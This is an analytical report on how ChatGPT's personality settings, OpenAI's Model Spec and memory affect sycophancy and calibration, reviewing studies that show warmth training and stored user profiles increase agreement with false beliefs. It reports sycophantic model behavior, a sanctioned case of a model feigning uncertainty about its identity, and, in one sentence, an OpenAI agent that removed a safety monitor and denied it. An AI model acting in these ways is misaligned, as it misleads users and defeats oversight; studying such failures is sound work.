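Uptake figures for study modes and parental controls would be especially informative. A study mode guides a student toward an answer instead of supplying it, so the student accepts some inconvenience now for a benefit later. Users of a calibrated setting would make a similar trade. Parental controls let a parent restrict a teenager's account, so the person who opts in isn't the one restricted. OpenAI's release notes from May to October 2026 contain no uptake figures for either. The relevant figures are the share of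 student users who turn on a study mode in a given month and the share of teenagers' accounts linked to a parent's account.

According to the release notes, more than 70% of users of ChatGPT's Health feature, which lets people connect medical records and fitness data, had chosen to let ChatGPT use that data without asking permission each time. In September 2026 OpenAI made this the default for new Health connections, unless users had chosen a different setting for all their connected apps.

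So most people will sometimes change a setting, at least among those who have already made the effort to connect their medical records. The Health setting also stops requests for permission, which interrupt the conversation and give people who tire of them an immediate reason to look for a way to turn them off. Overconfident answers don't irritate users in this way, because many will never discover which answers were wrong.

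### Who opts in

People who act on an assistant's answers without checking them have the most to gain from calibrated answers. They are unlikely to opt in, because a user who writes "tell me when you're unsure" must already suspect that the assistant sounds more certain than it should. The SINTEF participants who wanted more reliability or more pushback had often noticed errors or flattery in the standard version. Users who take the flattery as an honest opinion have no such reason to change the settings.

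People who become suspicious of an assistant may not change its settings either. In the Gmail research, few people turned on two-step login even after someone had hijacked their account. A person who has caught ChatGPT in a mistake may just be more careful for a day or two, without thinking of the settings menu.

A setting that few people use can still prevent a good deal of harm if those who opt in have the most at stake. Before GPT-5, Plus subscribers were at least seven times as likely as free users to choose a reasoning model on a given day. People who pay for an assistant probably use it more and for more important work, so they may encounter more errors, with worse consequences. Among the SINTEF participants, 89% used their customized assistant for practical help, including job-related writing, analysis and coding.

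The benefit of an optional setting depends on how skeptical the people who use it already are and how many questions they ask. Suppose 1,000 users each receive ten confident wrong answers a month. Fifty of them are skeptical and believe two of the ten, while the other 950 believe eight, for a total of 7,700 false beliefs. If the 50 skeptics write an instruction that halves the confident errors they receive, and they still believe the same proportion, they avoid 50 false beliefs, or 0.6% of the total. That is about a quarter of the 2.5% reduction we would expect if people who opt in were no more skeptical than anyone else. But if the skeptics also ask five times as many questions as other users, the instruction prevents 250 false beliefs out of 8,100, or 3%.

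Some people also choose a less critical assistant. In the SINTEF study, more participants sought emotional support or companionship than reliability or pushback. GPT-4o attracted a loyal following, although critics had called one version of it borderline sycophantic (Fortune, 2026). When OpenAI announced the model's retirement in January 2026, 0.1% of users still chose it each day, according to OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and older models*. Fortune estimated that this could mean about 100,000 people.

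The 0.1% figure understates demand for GPT-4o. OpenAI had restored the model only for paying subscribers, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI is retiring GPT-4o and three other legacy models tomorrow* (2026). If one user in twenty paid, 0.1% of all users would be 2% of those who had the choice. People preferred GPT-4o for various reasons, including its warmth, which doesn't have to come with flattery. But an option that lets a few users increase an assistant's candor can also let others reduce it.

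Customizing an assistant may also make people trust it more than they should. Several SINTEF participants felt more confident in the answers because they had set the tone, sources or boundaries themselves, and one said the customized assistant had "accuracy rates of over 90 percent". Skjuve and colleagues also cite an experiment in which people who had customized an AI were more forgiving of its mistakes. An instruction that makes people check less without making the answers more accurate could lead them to believe more errors.

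## What can users now tune in the main assistants, and why do developers offer it?

When OpenAI launched ChatGPT in November 2022, a user who wanted shorter or blunter replies had to ask for them in every conversation. The company added custom instructions in July 2023, at first only for paying subscribers. The original form had two boxes, one for facts about the user and one for how ChatGPT should respond.

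Two years later, in August 2025, OpenAI released GPT-5 with a menu of four preset personalities called Cynic, Robot, Listener and Nerd. With GPT-5.1 in November, it renamed Robot to Efficient and Listener to Friendly, and added Professional, Candid and Quirky. In December it added separate controls for warmth, enthusiasm, emoji, and headers and lists, which users can set to "More", "Less" or "Default".

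A menu of presets is easier to use than a blank text box, but it offers only the options the company thought to list. Of the presets, Candid sounds closest to calibrated assistance, but OpenAI described it as direct and encouraging, which concerns the assistant's tone more than its confidence in its answers.

In the autumn of 2026, ChatGPT still offered the four "More" and "Less" controls, alongside personalities, custom instructions and memory. According to OpenAI's help page, changing any of them affects the current chat and new ones, and alters ChatGPT's "vibe" but not its capabilities. OpenAI specifies that replies should stay as long and complete as before when a user chooses less warmth or less enthusiasm.

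OpenAI's sample replies suggest that tone and confidence are hard to separate. When asked for job interview tips, ChatGPT replies with more enthusiasm that preparation is "one of those things that pays off fast", and with less that preparation "is generally improved by" research and practice. Only the calmer reply has a qualifier, although both draw on the same knowledge. These are illustrations rather than measurements, but a user who turns up the enthusiasm could easily lose some qualifiers without having asked for more certainty. Training a model to sound warmer can also make it less accurate.

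### Why there is no control for calibration

None of the four controls sets how readily ChatGPT expresses uncertainty. OpenAI's release notes for late September and October 2026 list new voices, locked chats, and replies that mix text with diagrams and calculators, but no such setting.

One possible reason is that calibration doesn't suit a "More" or "Less" switch. Warmth is a matter of taste, so no setting is wrong, but confidence has a correct level, and moving the switch either way makes a well-calibrated assistant worse.

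Users could still reasonably choose how an assistant displays its uncertainty, such as with percentages or phrases like "I think". They could also choose how sure it must be before it answers at all, since a wrong answer matters more to a pharmacist than to someone playing a quiz. Neither choice would change the underlying estimate. ChatGPT users who want either control have to describe it in a custom instruction or a prompt.

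Other companies have offered similar controls. In March 2023, before ChatGPT had custom instructions, Microsoft let users of Bing Chat, the forerunner of its Copilot assistant, choose between Creative, Balanced and Precise replies. Grok, the assistant from Elon Musk's xAI, started later that year with a regular mode and a "fun" mode. In November 2024, Anthropic gave Claude Formal, Concise and Explanatory styles and let users create their own from writing samples. That same month, Google let paying Gemini users save facts and preferences for later conversations.

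| Assistant | Control | What the user could choose |
|---|---|---|
| Bing Chat, later Copilot | Conversation styles, March 2023 | Creative, Balanced or Precise |
| Grok | Modes, late 2023 | Regular or fun |
| Claude | Styles, November 2024 | Formal, Concise, Explanatory or a custom style |
| Gemini | Saved information, November 2024 | Facts and preferences in the user's own words |
| ChatGPT | Characteristics, December 2025 | More or less warmth, enthusiasm, emoji, and headers and lists |

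Microsoft came closest to offering calibrated assistance as a setting. It promised more factual replies from its Precise style, though a precise answer can still be wrong and sound certain. In October 2025 it added Real Talk, an optional Copilot style that challenges the user's assumptions. That addresses sycophancy, but an assistant that disputes a user's beliefs can still be overconfident about its own claims. None of the controls in the table sets how closely an assistant's confidence should match its accuracy.

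### The flattering update of April 2025

Two episodes in 2025 help explain why OpenAI moved toward letting users choose ChatGPT's personality. In late April, the company updated GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's standard model, but withdrew the update within days because it flattered users so heavily.

OpenAI later explained that user approval had influenced both the training and the testing of the update. In training, developers score a model's replies and adjust the model to produce more replies like those that score well. For this update, OpenAI had added a score based on ChatGPT users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company concluded that its changes together had weakened the influence of the main score, which had been limiting sycophancy. People sometimes prefer a reply that agrees with them, so a model trained on their ratings can learn to agree too much.

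OpenAI released the update even though some expert testers had reported that the model's behavior "felt" slightly off. In a May 2 post that quotes OpenAI's explanation, Willison (2025) notes that the company's automated evaluations "generally looked good". OpenAI also ran A/B tests, which compare the reactions of users on the new and old versions, and the small number of users who tried the update seemed to like it. Willison calls the decision to trust the evaluations and A/B tests over the testers the biggest mistake.

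A thumbs-up is a particularly weak measure of accuracy because people usually give it soon after reading a reply. Someone who has just been told that their business plan is brilliant can judge how pleasant the reply was, but may need a year to find out whether it was right. Asking more users wouldn't have solved this, since they would have rated the replies just as soon.

OpenAI found that memory, the information stored about a user, sometimes increased the flattery, though the company had no evidence of a broad effect.

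OpenAI first changed the hidden instructions that ChatGPT receives with every conversation, then restored the earlier version of the model. Both changes affected users who had not noticed the problem, including those who enjoyed the praise. At the same time, OpenAI said that no single default could suit 500 million weekly users and promised to let them choose from several default personalities.

### The complaints about GPT-5

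The second episode began in August 2025, when OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5. The company said the new model was less sycophantic, but many users found it cold and asked for the old one back. Platformer's *Three big lessons from the GPT-5 backlash* argues that the reaction showed how strongly people can bond with a model, even without AI-related delusions. It recommends that companies give users several months' notice before withdrawing a model and as much control as possible, or at least transparency where they can't offer control.

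Besides bringing GPT-4o back for subscribers, OpenAI made GPT-5 warmer about a week after its launch. Altman wrote on X that the company had learned it needed to let each user customize the model's personality more.

The first four personalities arrived on the same day as GPT-5, so OpenAI can't have created them in response to complaints about that model. They fit the promise the company made after the April episode. The larger menu in November and the controls for individual traits in December came after the August complaints and offered what many of the users who complained had asked for, including more warmth.

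Letting users choose a personality is a sensible answer to the August complaints, because some people want a friendly assistant and others find friendliness irritating. It does little about the April problem, because users who believed the praise had no reason to look for a blunter style.

OpenAI also has commercial reasons to offer the choice. A user who can make ChatGPT warmer has less reason to leave for a competitor, and the company can make its standard style a little cooler without losing everyone who preferred the old one. Platformer's account of users' attachment to GPT-4o suggests how many subscribers OpenAI might lose by offering only one style. The company says it aims to maximize users' autonomy and their ability to customize the assistant, as far as this is safe and feasible.

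### Who may override what

The menus are only one way to change how ChatGPT behaves. OpenAI's Model Spec sets out which instructions the model should follow when they conflict, and therefore who may switch off each default. The October 2025 version has five levels of authority. Nobody can override root rules, and only OpenAI can change system rules. OpenAI and developers, its term for businesses that build on its models, can change developer rules. Developers and users can explicitly override user-level rules, and context or a user's history is enough to override guidelines.

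In OpenAI's example of a guideline, the model should avoid swearing by default, but a user who asks it to talk like a realistic pirate implicitly lifts the restriction.

Three of the rules directly concern calibrated assistance. In *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, Mowshowitz lists them at the same levels in the February 2025 version.

| Rule, October 2025 | Level | Can a user or business switch it off explicitly? | Can context alone switch it off? | Can ChatGPT's customization override it? |
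|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Express uncertainty" | Guideline | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| "Don't be sycophantic" | User | Yes | No | No |
| "Do not lie" | User | Yes | No | No |

The last column is based on OpenAI's separate promise that, in ChatGPT and its other consumer products, customization and personalization will never override anything above the guideline level. Taken literally, this would stop users from switching off the rule against sycophancy with a custom instruction, although the Spec lets them do so explicitly. The two are consistent if the promise covers only features OpenAI builds, such as a Quirky preset or an inference from memory, and users' own written instructions keep their usual authority. On that reading, a preset may make ChatGPT hedge less but may not make it flatter people.

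OpenAI says it puts as many rules as possible at the guideline level to give users more power and avoid being paternalistic. That argument works better for rules about swearing than for rules about expressing uncertainty. Someone who asks the assistant to play a pirate has given a fairly clear sign of wanting pirate language, but it is harder to think of a casual remark that shows a person wants guesses stated as facts.

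The rule against lying still provides some protection, since under it the model should be forthright about its knowledge and confidence, and clarify uncertainty "whenever needed". The rule also covers withholding information that would materially change what the user believes. A relaxed conversation might therefore justify leaving out a routine "I think", but the model should not hide a doubt that matters to the user unless someone with the authority to do so explicitly tells it to.

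A business can switch off a default, and its customers can't restore it because developer instructions rank above those of users. In one of OpenAI's examples, a company tells the model that it is a bot called Fred, built on GPT-4, and that it should deny knowing this or deflect the question. A user asks whether it runs on GPT-4 and tells it to ignore any instruction to hide its identity. OpenAI approves of the reply "I'm not sure, I'm just a bot named Fred," which expresses uncertainty that the model doesn't have. OpenAI adds that a business that uses the model to mislead people may be breaking its usage policies, but it doesn't expect the model to enforce them.

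Users can also ask for falsehoods, usually for harmless reasons. If someone writing a satirical article asks for invented government statistics, the model may supply them, because the user has no reason to expect them to be true.

The model may also claim ignorance even when no one has switched off the rule. Root rules forbid it to reveal dangerous information, and a refusal can sometimes give the answer away. For example, a user might describe a way to combine three chemicals and ask whether it has any known applications, hoping to confirm a recipe for a weapon. OpenAI prefers that the model say it isn't aware of any. The company expects such cases to be extremely rare in normal use.

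OpenAI gives businesses this much freedom partly because it expects those that impose overly restrictive rules on their users to do worse in an open market. Competition may well discourage restrictions that users notice, such as a refusal to discuss common topics, but it is less likely to discourage an instruction to sound certain, because few users would notice it.

### The revision of October 2026

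OpenAI published a new version of its Model Spec on October 29, 2026. *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that models need to understand people's intentions and values so that they can use good judgment in situations their instructions don't cover.

The revision removed most of the detailed guidance on style, and style should now follow each user's preferences. KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026), an article on a German technology site, traces this change to OpenAI's published list of edits. Earlier versions had been more specific. OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec*, which accompanied the February 2025 version, describes one section on a warm, empathetic and helpful default manner and another on formatting, including the use of bullet points.

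What counts as style is open to dispute. Mowshowitz objects that OpenAI also removed the sections headed "Love humanity" and "Be curious", which had been user-level rules, because he doesn't regard them as matters of style. The same problem arises with expressions of uncertainty. OpenAI lists honesty and transparency among the new document's five core values, and Newsroom America reports that this includes being truthful about the model's uncertainty. A preference for friendly replies shouldn't affect that duty, but a user who prefers short, decisive answers may also be unknowingly asking for fewer words like "probably".

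The revision kept the system of levels, and Mowshowitz found no change in the section that contains the promise about customization in ChatGPT. But OpenAI lowered its rule on controlling the side effects of the model's actions from root level to user level. Press accounts of the revision mention no such change for the rules on uncertainty, sycophancy and lying, though these summaries don't list every rule's level. The October 2025 levels are therefore a good but uncertain guide to the present ones.

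By default, the model should still approach questions objectively unless someone explicitly asks it to take a side, and it should not infer such a request from what it thinks a user wants to hear. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values*, connects this default to the growing criticism of chatbots that flatter their users. In the 2025 version's example of an explicit request, a frustrated user exclaims that they don't want to hear about both sides. The model agrees to drop its usual balance for the rest of the conversation and mentions that the user can ask for the same in future ones.

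The new version also limits what the model may conclude from past conversations. KIberblick reports that it should not treat a request made in one context as a lasting preference unless the user says so. Someone who once asked for a confident sales pitch should not get equally confident answers about their medication a month later. Inferred preferences may never override an explicit instruction at the same or a higher level, so if a user has written "tell me when you're unsure," the model should keep doing so even if the user later seems impatient with caveats.

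Only another explicit instruction can replace a custom instruction that asks for careful answers. If "Express uncertainty" is still a guideline, a user who has written no such instruction lacks that protection.

These rules describe what OpenAI wants, but its models don't always follow them. The company wrote in October 2025 that its models "do not yet fully reflect" the Spec, and it used the same words about the new version a year later. Constantin cites a recent example from the week before the revision, when OpenAI disclosed that one of its agents, a model that carries out tasks on its own, had removed a safety monitor and then denied doing so.

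## Do tone settings and memory change how accurate the answers are?

OpenAI's personality menu for ChatGPT is based on the assumption that a model's style can change without changing the substance of its answers. *Customizing your ChatGPT personality*, published by OpenAI, says that a personality "only guides how ChatGPT communicates".

As with the enthusiasm control, OpenAI's sample replies for the presets differ both in tone and in how likely they make something sound. When a user asks whether they could teach a raccoon to use a tennis racket, the standard reply begins "Technically… maybe", the Efficient reply "Possible but limited", and the Candid reply "Short answer: not really". But a model's replies may vary this much between two attempts in the same style, so the samples are weak evidence that the presets cause the difference.

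### Training models to be warmer

Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) tested whether tone affects accuracy by making language models warmer and counting their mistakes, in *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*. The three Oxford researchers had released a first version in 2025 under a blunter title, *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable*.

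The researchers sampled 1,617 conversations, containing 3,667 replies, from a public collection of about 100,000 conversations between people and ChatGPT. They balanced the sample across factual questions, requests for advice, technical tasks and other types. They then instructed GPT-4o to rewrite every reply to sound warmer while preserving its exact meaning and facts.

The researchers then fine-tuned five models (Llama-8b, Llama-70b, Mistral-Small, Qwen-32b and GPT-4o) by training them a little further on the rewritten replies. Both the original and the warm version of each model answered 500 general-knowledge questions, 500 questions that invite common misconceptions, 500 medical exam questions and 125 questions about conspiracy theories and other disinformation.

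The warm versions made more mistakes on all four tests. Error rates rose by 8.6 percentage points on medical questions, 8.4 on misconceptions, 5.4 on disinformation and 4.9 on general knowledge. The average rise was 7.43 points after adjusting for differences between models and tests. That is large compared with the original models' error rates, which ranged from 4% to 35%, but smaller than the 10 to 30 points given in the paper's abstract.

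Ibrahim and colleagues measured accuracy, but their result also matters for calibration. If a warm model's answers sound as confident as before, a 7.43-point rise in errors widens its calibration gap by the same amount.

Each question also included an added sentence about the user's feelings, their relationship with the model, or how much was at stake. In other versions, the user stated a wrong answer as their own belief.

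| What the user's message contained | Extra errors by the warm models (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| The question alone | 7.4 |
| A statement of sadness | 11.9 |
| Admiration for the model or deference to it | 5.2 |
| A false belief about the answer | 11 |
| A false belief and an emotion | 12.1 |

Sadness had the largest effect of any single feeling, while anger and happiness made no significant difference. In one example from the study, a user who feels down writes that they think the Earth is flat. The original model corrects them, while the warm model offers sympathy and agrees.

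The researchers tested the main alternative explanations. Fine-tuning can damage a model's general abilities, but the warm versions did about as well as the originals on standard tests of knowledge and mathematics, except that Llama-8b lost 8.6 points on the knowledge test. The warm models also wrote shorter replies, and shorter replies contained more errors, but adjusting for length only reduced the average effect from 7.43 to 6.99 points.

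In the most informative check, three of the models were fine-tuned on the same conversations, but with replies rewritten in a cold style that was direct, concise and emotionally neutral. The change in errors ranged from a 3-point rise to a 13-point fall, so fine-tuning on rewritten conversations doesn't necessarily make a model less accurate.

The researchers compared only 50 of the warm replies with the originals, so they could have missed cases where GPT-4o softened a correction while adding sympathy. If the models learned to soften corrections from those replies, the results would show what happens when a developer produces warmth this way. They would still matter in practice, since many companies that build companion apps use similar methods.

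### From training to a menu

Choosing a personality from a menu doesn't retrain the model. If the menu works by adding hidden instructions to the conversation, it more closely resembles an experiment in which Ibrahim and colleagues prompted three models to be warm without retraining them. Accuracy usually fell less than it did with retraining, and the effect varied more between models and tests. But when the user stated a false belief, performance still fell by up to 14 points for Qwen-32b and 12 for Llama-70b.

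The training results apply more directly to the standard personality, which developers shape partly through training. If OpenAI trained GPT-5 on warmer replies in response to complaints that the model was cold, it risked the loss of accuracy that Ibrahim and colleagues found, and that loss would affect every user. But OpenAI's methods may be better than theirs and could reward warmth and accuracy together. All five models in the study are also old now.

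Two studies from 2026 tested personality prompts on other models, though neither used the presets that ChatGPT users see. The first, *The Alignment Floor* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), gave two models short personality descriptions and then presented them with 20 false claims that a user confidently believed. The table shows how often each model agreed with the claims.

| Personality in the prompt | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Amazon Nova Lite |
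|---|---|---|
| None | 15% | 30% |
| Creative and curious | 15% | 45% |
| Thorough and methodical | 15% | 40% |
| Bold, confident and enthusiastic | 15% | 50% |
| Warm, supportive and cooperative | 15% | 35% |
| Cautious and worried | 20% | 45% |

Zhang and colleagues conclude that a well-trained model such as Claude can take on different personalities safely, while Nova can't. The evidence is thin, with only 20 claims per personality. Claude's 15% is three claims out of 20, which is compatible with a true rate from about 5% to 36%. The warm personality raised Nova's rate by one claim.

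The researchers' main evidence is that all five personalities raised Nova's rate, and they put the probability of this by chance at 3.1% (0.5⁵). But that calculation treats the five comparisons as independent, even though they all use the same control. If the six rates differed only by luck, the control would be the lowest about one time in six, or 17%. The results for Nova are a reason to run a larger test, but they don't show which personalities are risky.

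The second study, *Too Nice to Tell the Truth* (2026), compared more and less agreeable personalities in 13 small open models. The link between agreeableness and sycophancy varied widely, and was absent or reversed in some models. Baseline sycophancy ranged from 12% to 100%, so a user's choice of model could matter more than the choice of personality.

OpenAI could settle the question for its own presets by testing each one on a few thousand factual questions, with and without a false belief stated by the user, and publishing the error rates. Until it does, the best guess is that a friendly preset on a current model lowers accuracy by less than the 7.43 points lost through training, and may not lower it at all.

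### Why warmth might cost accuracy

Ibrahim and colleagues suggest two explanations. Models may learn the trade-off from human writing, because people often soften the truth to be kind. Or the people who rate replies during training may prefer warm replies to correct ones, which teaches the model to put harmony ahead of accuracy.

*From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues at Meta, October 2026) examined the second explanation using three collections of human ratings. People preferred the more agreeable reply, but only slightly. The preferred reply was more agreeable than its rival more often than it was less agreeable, by margins of 10.6, 8.6 and 1.5 percentage points in the three collections. The margin was often largest where agreement was appropriate, for example when the user's claim was true.

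Whether raters prefer agreeable replies seems to depend on who the raters are. When a user made an invalid moral claim, voters on Chatbot Arena, a public website for comparing models, favored the more agreeable reply by 23.4 points. Raters in Community Alignment, a project designed to capture diverse values in five countries, slightly favored the less agreeable one. The Chatbot Arena result fits OpenAI's experience with thumbs-up ratings in April 2025.

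Developers also use other models to score replies against written criteria. The Meta team asked Claude Opus to write criteria for 20 desirable values, including supportiveness and empathy, without mentioning sycophancy. Some of the resulting criteria clearly reward it. For example, the criteria for social harmony give a model credit if it can "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong".

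The team then trained a small model, Llama 3.2 3B, with criteria that emphasized each value and, separately, with criteria that emphasized its opposite. Unwarranted agreement appeared in 39.9% of replies when the criteria emphasized the value and 36.9% when they emphasized its opposite. The difference is small, but it went in the same direction for all 20 values. The researchers had selected these values because they seemed likely to encourage sycophancy, and 20 values picked at random had mixed effects. The experiment therefore shows how a developer could cause sycophancy by accident, but not how often this happens. It also suggests that defining supportiveness to include telling people when they are wrong could help.

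### Memory and agreement

Because memory can fill up without any decision from the user, any sycophancy it causes also reaches people who never open the settings.

The most realistic evidence comes from 38 US college students who each sent a chatbot an average of 90 messages over two weeks. In *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, Jain, Park and colleagues (2026) turned each student's conversations into a memory profile. They gave five models these profiles along with posts from an internet forum where people ask whether they behaved badly in a dispute, then checked whether each reply contained any criticism of the poster.

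With a memory profile, overly agreeable replies increased by 45% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 33% for Claude Sonnet 4 and 16% for GPT 4.1 Mini. GPT 5.1 showed no significant change. Llama 4 Scout showed no change with the profile but became 25% more agreeable when it received the full conversations. It also became 15% more agreeable after artificial conversations that had nothing to do with the student, so some of the effect comes from having any long conversation in its context.

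Bhattacharjee and colleagues separated these influences more carefully, using 3,298 messages that were each designed to elicit agreement with a particular fictional user. They counted agreement only when the user's claim didn't warrant it. Placing a one-paragraph profile of that user directly before the message raised unwarranted agreement by an average of 7 percentage points across 14 models. The rise was 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus and 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini.

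A profile of someone else made little difference to unwarranted agreement, and a long conversation about mathematics, science and coding reduced it by 1.5 points. Models therefore seem to respond more to the information about the user in a profile than to the extra text. The user's profile also had less effect when a long technical conversation separated it from the message, adding 3.9 points instead of 7.

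Memory can also make a model worse at resisting false statements. In *OP-Bench*, by Hu, Long and colleagues (2026), GPT-4o-mini scored 81 out of 100 for resisting false statements without memory, and between 38 and 44 with four memory systems. Gemini 2.5 Flash's score fell from 89 to between 56 and 62. The systems often retrieved irrelevant memories, and the models gave them too much weight.

*PersistBench* (Pulipaka, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models and found a median failure rate of 97% for sycophancy caused by memory. The researchers used an automated search to find combinations of memories and questions that made models fail. The figure therefore shows that almost every model has this weakness, but it doesn't measure how often users encounter it.

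### Why one study found no such effect on factual questions

Kelley and Riedl reported a more reassuring result in *Personalization Increases Affective Alignment but Has Role-Dependent Effects on Epistemic Independence* (March 2026). They gave nine models 499 philosophy questions and 500 law questions, each with one right answer, and had the user insist on a wrong one. Accuracy fell by an average of 14 points in philosophy and 15 in law. When they added a description of the user's age, job, personality and other traits, the drops were 15 and 16 points. The user's insistence caused almost all of the drop, and for most models the description didn't significantly change how often they gave in.

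The descriptions of the user did change the tone. A judge model compared replies written with and without a description, and rated the personalized reply more emotionally validating about 64% of the time in moral disputes (50% would mean no difference) and 66% in personal advice. But in personal advice, the personalized reply was more accepting of the user's view of the problem only 27% of the time. Information about the user apparently helped the models question whether the user was asking the right thing.

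In debates, by contrast, when a user simply disagreed with a model's argument, the model usually sounded less confident if it had a description of the user. In a check on one model, basic facts such as age, education and income were enough to lower its confidence. These debates had no right answer, so the drop can't count as an error. Still, a user's income is not evidence about whether biofuels are sustainable, so learning it wouldn't make a well-calibrated assistant less confident.

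The type of personalization explains much of the conflict with the other studies. Kelley and Riedl assigned descriptions at random, so a user's traits were rarely relevant to the law or philosophy question. Bhattacharjee and colleagues also found little effect when the profile belonged to the wrong person. Their 7-point rise came from profiles that matched the user's claim.

The effect of memory on accuracy also depends on the task. *Recalling Too Well* (Bensal, Magnuson and colleagues, 2026) tested three commercial memory systems by having a simulated user express a misconception in one conversation and a model later answer a related question. It measured how often the model switched to the user's wrong answer on questions it had answered correctly without any history. For GPT-5.2 with a memory system called Mem0, the rate was 3.5% on science and medical questions but 41.2% on moral questions.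 When GPT-5.2 could read the whole earlier conversation instead, the rates were 1.1% and 5.7%.

| Study | What the model knew about the user | Task | Effect on agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kelley and Riedl | Random personal traits | Law and philosophy questions | No systematic change |
| Bhattacharjee and colleagues | A different person's profile | Messages that invite agreement | Little change |
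| Bhattacharjee and colleagues | A matching profile | Messages that invite agreement | Up 7 points on average |
| Jain and colleagues | A profile from two weeks of chats | Judging the user's conduct | Up 16% to 45% in three models, no significant change in two |
| Bensal and colleagues | The user's mistaken belief | Science and medicine | 3.5%, against 1.1% with the full conversation |
| Bensal and colleagues | The user's mistaken belief | Moral questions | 41.2%, against 5.7% with the full conversation |

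Personalization generally does the most harm when the stored information bears on the question and the answer is a matter of judgment. It does the least when the information is irrelevant and the model knows the answer. OP-Bench found large effects on matters of fact, but this is consistent with the pattern because its false statements concerned subjects in the user's profile.

Kelley and Riedl used posts from the same forum as Jain and colleagues but found no consistent change in how much blame the models assigned. They first rewrote the posts in neutral language, which may have removed much of what makes a model side with the poster. They also tested different models and used short invented descriptions instead of profiles from real conversations.

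The effects also vary by model, and a model that is barely affected by tone settings may still be affected by memory. Claude Sonnet 4.6 barely reacted to the personality prompts in Zhang and colleagues' small test. But on the moral questions, it adopted the user's mistaken view 40.2% of the time with Mem0, compared with 1.6% with the full conversation.

### When memory corrects errors

Stored information can also make answers more accurate. When Bensal and colleagues had the simulated user express a correct belief, memory corrected 38% to 43% of the models' wrong answers on science and medicine, and 72% to 87% of those on moral questions.

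These percentages apply to far fewer answers than the harm from false beliefs does. Without memory, GPT-5.2 got only about 5% of the moral questions wrong, so even correcting 87% of those errors would raise its accuracy by less than 5 points. False beliefs stored in Mem0 lowered its accuracy by 39 points, from 94.8% to 55.7%. If the correction rates hold for GPT-5.2, about 90% of a user's stored moral beliefs would have to be right before memory improved its accuracy overall.

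Memory is more likely to improve answers about science and medicine. GPT-5.2 got 12% of those questions wrong without memory, so a user's correct beliefs could raise accuracy by about 5 points, while false ones lower it by about 2. Memory would help on average if the user were right more than about a third of the time. A nurse's stored medical knowledge could therefore improve the answers she gets, although an occasional misconception would also influence them.

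Much of the harm arises because memory systems tend to extract short statements from the user's messages and discard the assistant's replies. If a user says that stealing from a rude employer is fair and the assistant objects, the system may store only the user's opinion, so the next conversation starts without the objection.

Bensal and colleagues found that users can reduce this problem themselves. When the simulated user accepted the assistant's correction, Mem0's sycophancy rate on moral questions fell from 42.1% to 6.9%, presumably because the system stored the change of mind. But if a user closes the window without saying they accept the correction, the system has no change of mind to store.

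Developers can do more by changing what the system stores. When Bensal and colleagues replaced Mem0's extracted statements with a summary of both sides of the conversation, sycophancy on moral questions fell from 41% to 12.8%. Accuracy on a separate test of recall of past conversations rose slightly, from 73.6% to 75.7%. A warning that memories might contain misconceptions helped less and slightly reduced recall. The summaries may work less well over months of use, since the researchers had no method for updating them when a user's views changed. They also tested products sold to software developers, so we can't tell from their results how the built-in memory of ChatGPT or Gemini would perform.

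### What tests without personalization miss

Developers usually test a model by sending it one question at a time, with no history and no information about the user. The resulting error rate reflects the model's default behavior only if real users get similar answers.

Wang and colleagues tested in 2025 whether tone settings and memory change accuracy, with 400 ChatGPT users and 400 Gemini users. The participants logged in to their own accounts, pasted in 13 prompts and copied the replies into a survey. The researchers also sent the same prompts repeatedly to the same models, GPT-4o mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash, without a user account.

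Answers differed considerably between logged-in users and tests without an account. When the prompt asked for five companies to recommend, the model named Tesla 93% of the time and Patagonia 91% without an account, but 35% and 37% for logged-in users. On one medical question with four options, logged-in users received all four as answers, including some that never came up in the tests without an account. Two people could therefore get different medical answers to the same question without knowing it.

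We can't tell from the study how much accuracy falls in general. Only four of the 13 prompts had right answers, and the researchers picked those four because the models' answers already varied. Memory may also not be the only cause. ChatGPT and Gemini add hidden instructions that are absent when the model is tested directly. These could change the answers for everyone, so they are less likely to explain the variation between users.

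The researchers simulated ten users, some with a conversation history and others with a short profile, and gave the models 514 questions from MMLU, a standard test of knowledge. Scores varied more between these users than between repeated runs without personalization, and Gemini scored lower for every simulated user than in any unpersonalized run. The variation was comparable to the 3.7 points that separated the first and fifth models on a public ranking at the time. A company that chooses the model with the higher score on a standard test could therefore end up with the one that is less accurate for its users.

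Standard tests can miss the effects of tone. The warm models that Ibrahim and colleagues trained did about as well as the originals on MMLU, but their errors became most frequent when a user sounded sad or stated a false belief. To find out whether its default is well calibrated, a developer would need to test it with such messages and repeat the test with memory switched on.

Wang and colleagues recommend adding simulated users to standard tests, and ask companies to give researchers anonymized or artificial profiles that resemble real users. Realistic profiles matter because invented ones can exaggerate the problem. On the recommendation questions, the models' answers tended to vary even more between invented profiles than between real users. Most of the research on memory and sycophancy also relies on invented users, so it may overstate the effects in ordinary conversations.

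## Can users get calibrated answers by asking for them?

A single instruction can change how often a model guesses. In their 2026 paper, Kalai and colleagues gave GPT-5-mini the 4,326 short factual questions in SimpleQA. Without special instructions, the model declined to answer 63.2% of them and got 20.8% wrong. When instructed never to abstain, it declined only 1.5% and got 76.7% wrong. Right answers rose from 16.0% to 21.8%, so the instruction produced almost ten new errors for each new right answer.

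Users who ask for caution want the reverse, which is harder to achieve because the model has to withhold its wrong answers and still give its right ones. Most experiments on such requests use short questions and send the prompt directly to the model, so they only roughly show what a custom instruction does in ChatGPT.

### Explicit confidence targets

In 2025, Kalai and colleagues proposed telling a model how sure it must be before it answers. They call this threshold, t, an explicit confidence target. The instruction also includes the scoring rule: a right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t) points.

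If the model's chance of being right is p, its expected score for answering is p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t). This simplifies to (p − t)/(1 − t), which is positive only when p is greater than t.

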